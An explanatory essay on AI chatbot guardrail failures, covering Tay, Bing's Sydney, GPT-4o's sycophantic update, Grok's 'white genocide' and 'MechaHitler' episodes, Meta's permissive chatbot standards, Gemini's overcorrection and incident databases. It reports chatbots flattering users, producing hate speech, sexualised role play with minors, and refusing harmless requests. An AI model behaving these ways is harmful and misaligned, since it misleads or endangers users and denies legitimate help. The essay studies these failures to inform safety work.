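# How companies and regulators handle guardrail failures in AI chatbots

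## What counts as a guardrail failure in a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The best known include ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. This ability can help a student revise for an exam or a stalker draft threats, so companies add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful output or helping someone who means harm. A guardrail failure occurs when a publicly available chatbot causes or enables harm because a guardrail was missing, broke, was bypassed by a user, or produced a warning that nobody acted on.

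### Tay and Bing

Microsoft had two of the earliest public failures. One was Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took Tay offline, and on 25 March the company's head of research apologised for the messages (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

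Withdrawing a chatbot works at once, but the company loses the whole product. Microsoft chose a smaller remedy this time, for the chatbot it added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Journalists and researchers had drawn the chatbot into long, emotional exchanges, in which it took on a persona that became known as Sydney, after Microsoft's internal code name. In *The new Bing & Edge*, published a week after launch, Microsoft traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long chat, and tended to mirror the user's tone.

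On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns a session and 50 a day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn was one question and one reply, and Microsoft reckoned that the vast majority of users found their answer within five. The cap kept people out of the long conversations where the model misbehaved, but it didn't change the model itself. By 8 March, Microsoft had begun to relax the cap, allowing ten turns a session and 120 a day (Digital Trends, 2023).

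### What one message passes through

Chatbot products now have more protections than a limit on the number of turns in a conversation. A frightened parent and a person thinking of suicide might use exactly the same words to ask how much of a drug amounts to an overdose.

The company has usually decided in writing how its chatbot should respond well before the message arrives. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a usage policy that considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to a person's autonomy. Outside specialists in subjects such as child safety and terrorism then try difficult prompts on the model to find gaps in the policy. OpenAI's usage policies tell people what they may do with ChatGPT, while a separate document, the Model Spec, describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)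 distinguishes hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule may apply to the overdose question. The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave self-harm instructions as an example of harm that a model could do simply by obeying, and reserved certain categories for refusal or for "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

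Companies differ in how much of this they publish. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched four developers' websites in December 2025. They found policies on both self-harm and hate speech from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but found neither from xAI. xAI may still have such policies internally, and its technical documents do describe refusals of harmful requests, but outsiders have fewer published commitments to hold it to.

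Developers use safety training to teach the model the policy. They begin with the training data. OpenAI (2025), for example, says it filters out child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Later they score the model's answers to sample requests and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, because it wanted Claude to respond with care and not simply refuse to talk. Before release, Anthropic's staff test the model on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grading.

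Other limits are built into the product and depend on who seems to be asking. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, which include the account's age, the hours when its owner is active and the owner's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, or the company is unsure, the account gets a version of ChatGPT that restricts depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play and several other kinds of content.

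The product also places a system prompt before the user's words, a set of standing instructions for the model, usually in plain prose, written by the company offering the chatbot. Anthropic publishes some of its own. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared successive versions and found a new paragraph close to the overdose question. For illegal drugs, it directs Claude to give overdose signs and dangerous interactions but no guidance on dosing. Willison also learned that the published text omitted instructions on when Claude may end a conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes one version and uses others, so outsiders can inspect only part of this layer.

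A classifier is a separate program that labels text or images as allowed or not. A company can run one on the user's message and another on the chatbot's reply. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, flagged content in ChatGPT usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply. Anthropic also has the gentler option of adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer.

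Running a powerful classifier on every message takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that reduces this by running a lighter check on every message and passing only suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic from December 2025, the system added about 3.5% to the computation required and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

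The last layer monitors accounts over weeks or months, because some dangers show only in a pattern. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation or account and trained reviewers then read it in context. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, ban all of the user's accounts, or pass the case on for deeper investigation. When OpenAI judges that a threat to others is imminent and credible, it notifies the police.

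This arrangement is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards so that one failure does less damage. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If the written policy is wrong, training and classifiers that follow it will be wrong in the same way.

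### Developers, deployers and everyone else

More than one company may control these layers. The developer builds and trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but thousands of businesses build chatbots on someone else's model, and some guardrails do not come with the model. The system prompt that protects users of Anthropic's own apps does not apply when another business connects to Claude directly, so that business has to write its own. Anthropic suggests that such customers restrict users to a limited set of prompts, add their own filters and suspend repeat offenders. Developers still have some control over deployers' products. OpenAI can block an individual user of a deployer's product, or cut off the deployer after repeated violations.

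The user may suffer the harm or cause it. Often the victim is a third party who never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered. Regulators enforce statutes on privacy, online safety or consumer protection, and can usually open investigations themselves. Courts decide what the parties owe each other, but only after somebody brings a case.

### Five kinds of failure

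Failures differ in where the fault lies, and so in who has to mend it.

1. The policy allowed the harm. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots permitted romantic role play with children.
2. Nobody had built the guardrail. Bing's chatbot met the public without a tight limit on the length of a conversation.
3. An update broke it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.
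4. Users got round it. Microsoft explained Tay's behaviour this way.
5. Staff saw the warning and did not act on it, or not far enough. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, but had not told the police.

The Meta case is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because a chatbot that flirted with a child was following the company's own rules, and any test that graded its answers against those rules would have passed it. In August 2025 Global News carried a Reuters report on the rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages that allowed this after Reuters asked about them, and later called their inclusion an error. The US senator Edward Markey wrote to the company that it was inexplicable and unacceptable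 that this had ever happened. The case is a good argument for publishing such rules. OpenAI also argues that a public text lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

Real cases often fit more than one heading, and companies have a reason to prefer the fourth because it puts users at fault. Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on an attack but also admitted that it had overlooked the weakness, which comes close to saying that nobody had built the guardrail.

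### When the guardrail stops the wrong person

Guardrails also fail when they block or distort harmless requests. For example, a filter that blocks all talk of overdoses also blocks a frightened parent asking about one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier for user messages. Because people can have legitimate reasons to discuss self-harm, violence and hacking, each of the classifier's rules specifies what to let through, such as journalism or support for victims, as well as what to stop.

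Adding layers makes wrongful blocks more common. If seven independent checks each stop 1% of harmless messages, together they stop about 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷). *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, uses a different estimate for each of its seven layers and arrives at 7.8%, which it calls unacceptable for a public service. It proposes letting a single flag raise a risk score without blocking anything, and using one of the checks only for high-risk queries, which brings the estimate below 3%. These figures are modelled, while the 0.05% refusal rate in the Claude trial came from real traffic. That rate includes justified refusals, but it covers one classifier system aimed at a narrow class of dangers, not everything a product might refuse. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would refuse half a million of them.

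Some of these errors result from deliberate choices about which mistake is worse. OpenAI treats users of uncertain age as minors, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenagers' version, who must give an outside company a selfie video or an identity document to get out. Other cases depend on what one counts as harm. Claude's system prompt contains an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. The example response declines because the hedgehog is plainly Sonic, a protected character, and supplies a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and got the axolotl. Anthropic intended that result, though it is hard to see how the hedgehog would have hurt anyone.

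### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has defined terms for recording such events. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the term includes near misses.

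Several of their clarifications matter for chatbots. Misuse counts, so a company cannot exclude an event because the user broke the rules. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. A death or serious harm to someone's health makes an incident serious, and small incidents can add up to a serious one.

On these definitions, a tester who gets round a filter and reports it privately has found a hazard. If somebody then uses the same trick to make and post a sexual image of a neighbour, that is an incident and also a guardrail failure. The OECD runs a public monitor of such events, and its entry *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* classes Grok's sexualised images of real people as an incident because the harm had already happened. The entry was written by software, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Classing an event as an incident does not establish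 who is to blame. When a family sues over a suicide, the two sides often dispute whether the chatbot "led to" the death, even indirectly.

Incident counts need similar care. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and its percentages describe those reports, not the risk to a child who uses a chatbot. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how news coverage shifts among subjects such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. A rise in child safety's share may mean that more children were harmed or that reporters covered the subject more.

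## Why do chatbots behave differently from how they were designed?

A chatbot's behaviour emerges from the model's training, the instructions sent with each message, the conversation so far and the rules staff use to judge a good answer, rather than being written out line by line. A mistake in any of these can change overnight how a chatbot treats millions of people. Outsiders usually see only the strange replies, but in several cases since 2024 the company has explained the cause or a reporter has obtained the document behind it.

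### A training update that rewarded flattery

OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 because it expected the changes to be subtle. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem OpenAI published a week later, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from the scores that OpenAI gives a model's sample answers during training. Each score combines several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

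The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen, since OpenAI has not published the real weights. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer wins. If a fifth of the weight moves to the thumbs ratings, it still leads by 0.72 to 0.58. If two fifths moves, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher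 on the primary signal.

The example also shows why engineers can miss the problem. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight will both look safe if engineers test them separately. OpenAI described a similar problem with its update, which combined the new signal with other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

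OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. Some of the staff who chat at length with each new model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said the model felt slightly off, but they worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

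None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that told a lonely person what they wanted to hear would pass.

OpenAI trusted its good test results over the concerns of a few experts, a decision it later said was "the wrong call". The A/B test was particularly unsuited to evaluating this update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test as well, so the company ends up checking the model with the same flawed measure that it used in training.

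OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the sycophantic model for three to five days.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post about OpenAI's longer second account, Willison (2025) recalled criticising the first as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI identified the extra signal and the missing test, admitted that it had launched despite its testers' doubts, and promised that behaviour problems could block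 future launches even when the A/B test looked good.

GPT-4o was still not safe to confide in after OpenAI rolled back the April update. OpenAI later admitted in a post on changes to ChatGPT that 4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced 4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than 4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

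### New instructions for the same model

Training a model takes a lot of work, but editing its system prompt takes a few minutes and has an immediate effect. This makes the prompt useful for quick repairs, which is how OpenAI used it that Sunday night, but it also makes it easy to introduce new problems. Edits to the system prompt of xAI's Grok caused failures twice in 2025. Both were public because users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a reply that everyone can see.

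On 14 May 2025 Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has often promoted the claim that white South Africans face a genocide, but a South African court has rejected it.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, which had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the statement and notes that xAI did not say who had made the change. The replies went on for several hours. xAI timed the start of the change to the minute, but the passages that Platformer quotes give no time for its removal. The company normally reviewed changes to the prompt, and it admitted that this process "was circumvented",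 as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

An instruction written for one subject can also affect others. The day after the South African replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests the two incidents are linked. The altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and Grok may have applied that to history in general. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the text of the altered prompt came from Grok itself, and chatbots often invent such text.

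The July failure was worse. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". In a thread on X, xAI (2025) traced this to an update to the code that prepares the bot's input. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, accidentally added a block of discarded instructions to what the model received. xAI said the language model itself was not involved.

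The block contained eleven instructions, most of them routine, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the block to see whether the problem went away. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

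Those three instructions led the model to match the posts around it, whereas a person given them would probably have written some cheeky jokes. When somebody tagged Grok in a thread full of hatred, the thread became part of the model's input, and the instructions prioritized fitting in over refusing. xAI said that Grok had ignored its "core values" to be engaging and had reinforced the leanings users brought to the conversation, including hate speech.

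xAI switched off @grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, a little over 16 hours after the update. People could still use the chatbot privately, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, a report for CNN. By xAI's own account, its staff had noticed the replies that morning, so the faulty instructions stayed live for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong.

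After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Those measures made sense as a response to an employee editing the prompt, but in July the bad instructions came through the surrounding code. xAI says it tests both the model and the whole @grok system before releasing changes, but it did not say whether it had tested the July update this way. It later said it had added new pre-release checks.

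### Why long conversations wear safeguards down

A chatbot's behavior can also change during a long conversation, even when the company has not modified it. On 26 August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. It says that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

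OpenAI did not explain the mechanism. The way these products work suggests some likely reasons, though nobody should mistake them for the company's findings.

Each time the user sends a message, the product feeds the system prompt and the conversation back into the model, which continues the text. At first the input is mostly the company's instructions and one question, but after several hundred messages it is nearly all conversation. A language model learns to produce text that fits what came before, so if the last hundred messages have treated suicide as a private matter between two friends, a reply in the same spirit fits better than a sudden hotline number. Microsoft saw something like this in 2023, when Bing's chatbot took on the tone of its users in long sessions. The July instructions to Grok explicitly told it to match users' tone.

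Chatbots probably also behave unexpectedly because some conversations differ from the examples used in safety training. Models are less predictable in unfamiliar situations, and a conversation that has run for weeks is unfamiliar if most of the examples were short. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the product has to drop or condense part of it, which may include the message in which the user first said they wanted to die.

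Sometimes the danger is spread across several messages, none of which looks bad alone. A question about how long a house will be empty is more alarming after an hour of threats against the person who lives there, but a filter that judges one message at a time would miss this. OpenAI admitted in its August statement that some content also got through because its classifier underestimated how serious it was.

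OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to connect warning signs over the course of a conversation and published test results in May 2026. Its researchers built test conversations that imitate high-risk situations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

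These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates, but they imply that the earlier version failed at least a third of the self-harm tests. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it started at no more than about 67%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at no more than 50%. The actual failure rate on these tests may have been much higher than a third, but OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the results do not measure failures in ordinary use. OpenAI also did not say how long the conversations were, so the results do not show when the weakening begins.

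Starting a new chat should clear away the drift, and Microsoft relied on this when it capped Bing sessions. But a new chat also removes earlier warning signs. Someone may describe a plan on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about it in a new chat on Tuesday. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier danger signs that a separate model writes and the product keeps for a limited time. With these notes, GPT‑5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, gave safe responses 52% more often in tests of harm to others that ran across several conversations, and 39% more often in tests of suicide and self-harm.

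The notes can be inaccurate. In over 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is decent, but a mistaken note could make ChatGPT wary of someone who had only planned a crime novel. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how users rated ordinary chats with and without the notes.

All these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own product. OpenAI has described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, a sign that its earlier ones did not cover such conversations well enough.

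### When the policy is the problem

At Meta, the problem was in the written rules. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz obtained the company's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots.

The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception that let the chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also let it invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, if it said the story was untrue.

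Other parts of the document were strict, or at least careful. The chatbots could not encourage crime or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. If someone asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, they could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. The people who wrote rules this detailed had presumably also read the pages on children.

According to the document, the replies it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But if the people who score sample replies have to mark a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, training on those scores will do little to make such replies rare.

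The standards may have come from Meta's habits as a social network. A company that moderates other people's posts decides what is bad enough to take down, and it leaves up a lot of unpleasant material. If it applies the same test to a chatbot, it allows its own product to produce such material. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that hosting this material differs from producing it. Douek said the law had not settled the matter, but "morally, ethically and technically, it’s clearly a different question."

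Meta's chatbots sometimes went beyond even the permissive standards that Horwitz obtained. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found them taking part in sexual role play with users of all ages, including graphic descriptions of children's bodies. Meta also had a stricter policy that contradicted those standards. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that company policy prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

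### Overcorrection

Google's trouble in February 2024 came from a guardrail that overcorrected. Gemini had begun generating pictures of people early that month, and users soon found that it drew racially diverse people when they asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or the American Founding Fathers (see examples in MobileSyrup, 2024). Google disabled the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

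In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, apologised on Google's behalf and gave two causes, which The Decoder (2024) quotes. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, so that a request for a doctor, say, would not always produce a white man, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

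The first cause is an ordinary engineering mistake. Google tried to correct a real bias in its image generator by making it vary the people it drew, but didn't specify when to leave the correction out, so the tool applied it everywhere. A person asked to draw "a group of German soldiers in 1943" would understand that this request, unlike "a group of people", already implies what they look like, but the tool had not learned to make that distinction.

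The second cause is less clear, because Google said that the model became more cautious but not why. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can easily teach it to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, and this may be what happened. A company that tests only whether its tool blocks bad pictures will not notice this problem, because a tool that refuses every request would pass the test.

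### Can outsiders check the explanations?

A chatbot's behaviour is easier to establish than its causes. Thousands of people saw Grok's replies and saved copies, which preserved a record when many of the May posts later disappeared from X. Anyone with a ChatGPT account in late April 2025 could see that it had started flattering users. The companies differ a good deal in how much of their explanations of the causes outsiders can test.

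xAI's explanation of the July failure is partly testable because the company had begun publishing Grok's prompts. The published text does contain a suspicious change. Over the weekend before the failure, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as they were well substantiated. It removed the line on Tuesday 8 July, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Many people took this to be the cause. xAI's later explanation did not mention it and blamed the discarded instructions.

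In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and could not find it. Its absence is consistent with xAI's account that separate code added the line, but also with xAI having published its prompts incompletely. Willison notes that xAI was updating the public copy by hand. In either case, the published prompt did not include everything the model received, so nobody outside xAI could have used it to predict the failure or confirm the cause.

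A better test is when the antisemitic replies began, which anyone with a large enough set of Grok's dated replies could check. If the weekend's instruction was enough to cause them, they should have begun before 11 p.m. on Monday, when xAI says the discarded block went live. If they began only afterwards, xAI's account looks stronger.

Grok's antisemitic posts are hard to attribute to a single cause. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post from 12 July in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI said the same day that the cause was independent of the underlying model. Both can be true in a sense, because the instructions may have drawn out something the model had picked up from its training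 data. If so, xAI's account explains the trigger but leaves out the model's part in the failure.

The historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had manipulated Grok into its posts and called xAI's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. A tendency to copy the thread cannot explain those references on its own, but the instruction not to fear giving offence might.

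A published prompt also doesn't show whether a company has changed the model in other ways. In February 2025, xAI briefly barred Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. It blamed a former OpenAI employee and reversed the change. In April, Grok's answers to the same questions were still milder than before, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder concluded that the company might be using other controls, such as further training. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those controls too.

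OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is more detailed than xAI's and harder to check. Nobody outside the company has the weights of the reward signals, the results of the A/B test or the testers' comments. The rollback made checking harder still, because it removed the faulty version that outside researchers would have wanted to examine. The best reason to believe the explanation is that it embarrasses OpenAI. A company inventing an excuse would be unlikely to add that its own experts had sensed a problem and that it had launched the update anyway. This supports OpenAI's account of the launch decision more than its account of the mechanism, which the company itself called an early assessment. Google's apology is also believable because it is embarrassing, and also hard to check, but it gives much less detail.

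Meta's explanation, that the passages on children were "erroneous", was the shortest and has been the most seriously challenged. The list of people who had approved the document already made a drafting mistake hard to believe. New Mexico was suing Meta over the safety of children on its platforms when Reuters published its report, and the state obtained internal messages through the court. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages.

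In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played under-18s. Meta's head of global safety agreed. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. By then, employees were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether this was really what Meta wanted its products to be known for.

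Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages. According to one, he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers at least, and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. Stone cited this in Meta's defence and accused the state of cherry-picking. The messages are about the companion chatbots, not the drafting of the standards, so they do not prove that any of Meta's leaders approved the passages Reuters found. But they make it hard to believe that Meta's rules allowed romance between chatbots and minors because nobody had thought about it.

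A New Mexico jury found in spring 2026 that Meta had fallen short on its promise to protect children online, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). That finding addresses a broader question than how Meta's chatbot standards came to be written. Meta refused to give Reuters the corrected standards, and revised guidelines for its contractors became public in September 2025 because Business Insider obtained a copy (Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*).

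## What do companies do once a failure is known?

A company that learns its chatbot has caused harm can restrict the product, look for the cause, fix the fault, tell the people affected, compensate them, or dispute that anything went wrong. Most do several of these at once. The best evidence on how often each happens comes from three public databases that collect news reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database gives each event a unique identifier, a practice borrowed from aviation safety and software security. The AIAAIC Repository focuses on harm to society and who is accountable for it. The OECD's monitor tracks news worldwide in near real time and is by far the largest.

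### What the press reports

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026) combined the three databases into 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from the OECD. For each entry, they took one news article, normally the first the database linked to the event, and had the language model GPT-5-mini list every step anyone had taken in response. The model found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more. The same model sorted the remaining 6,893 records by type of response, giving each up to five labels.

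The researchers started from a list of 23 types that MIT had drawn up from 831 recommended safety measures. Those measures are what a careful organisation plans in advance, such as board oversight, testing and staged releases. Real companies also pull products, get sued and deny everything, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types, which makes 32. Seven of the nine belong to four new categories:

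- corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature or leaving a country
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, from lawsuits to regulators' orders
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or removal from an app store
- avoidance and denial

The other two additions are the investigation of a particular incident, and training or support for staff, users and victims.

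Depending on the database, the nine added types make up 36.9% to 41.9% of the labels, and 76.9% to 80.5% of the records have at least one of these types. The second range makes lawsuits and denials seem more common than they are, because many of those records are included because of an ordinary investigation. Between 52.9% and 62.4% of records have a label from the four new categories.

| Response | Share of records, lowest to highest database |
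|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29.2–42.1% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigation is the most common of the 32 individual types of response (the legal row combines two) and one of the easiest for a company to announce.

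In the databases, a restriction appears in a quarter of records at most, although companies did restrict or withdraw the product in several famous chatbot failures. Microsoft withdrew Tay, Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and xAI switched off @grok. Part of the gap probably comes from using only the first article. A reporter who wrote about GPT-4o's flattery on the weekend after its release, for example, could not have mentioned the rollback, which had not happened yet.

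The figures also cover AI systems of every kind and responses by anyone, including courts, regulators and the police. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have separately tagged reports that contain a formal response, meaning a public statement by the organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system that at least acknowledges the incident directly. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 48 incidents with such a response, while Popchanovska and colleagues' model found some sort of reaction in 1,136 of the same database's 1,200 entries. The two numbers can't be turned into a rate, because the tagging started late and the studies cover different periods. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what the press records as a response to an AI failure either comes from someone other than the company or is a company statement that acknowledges very little.

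To check the model's sorting, two people labelled 300 of the records without seeing its answers. Both they and the model had only the names of the types to work from, without definitions. Popchanovska and colleagues compared the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two readers share by the number of different labels they used between them. If one reader chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit" and another chooses "investigation" and "compensation", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, and the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. Those scores are good enough for broad totals. But the two people chose identical labels for only 81 of the 300 records, which shows that the categories are blurry.

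Extracting the statements, the step before sorting, matters more for anyone who wants to know what companies did. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, so "the company said it had removed the feature" could become "the company removed the feature".

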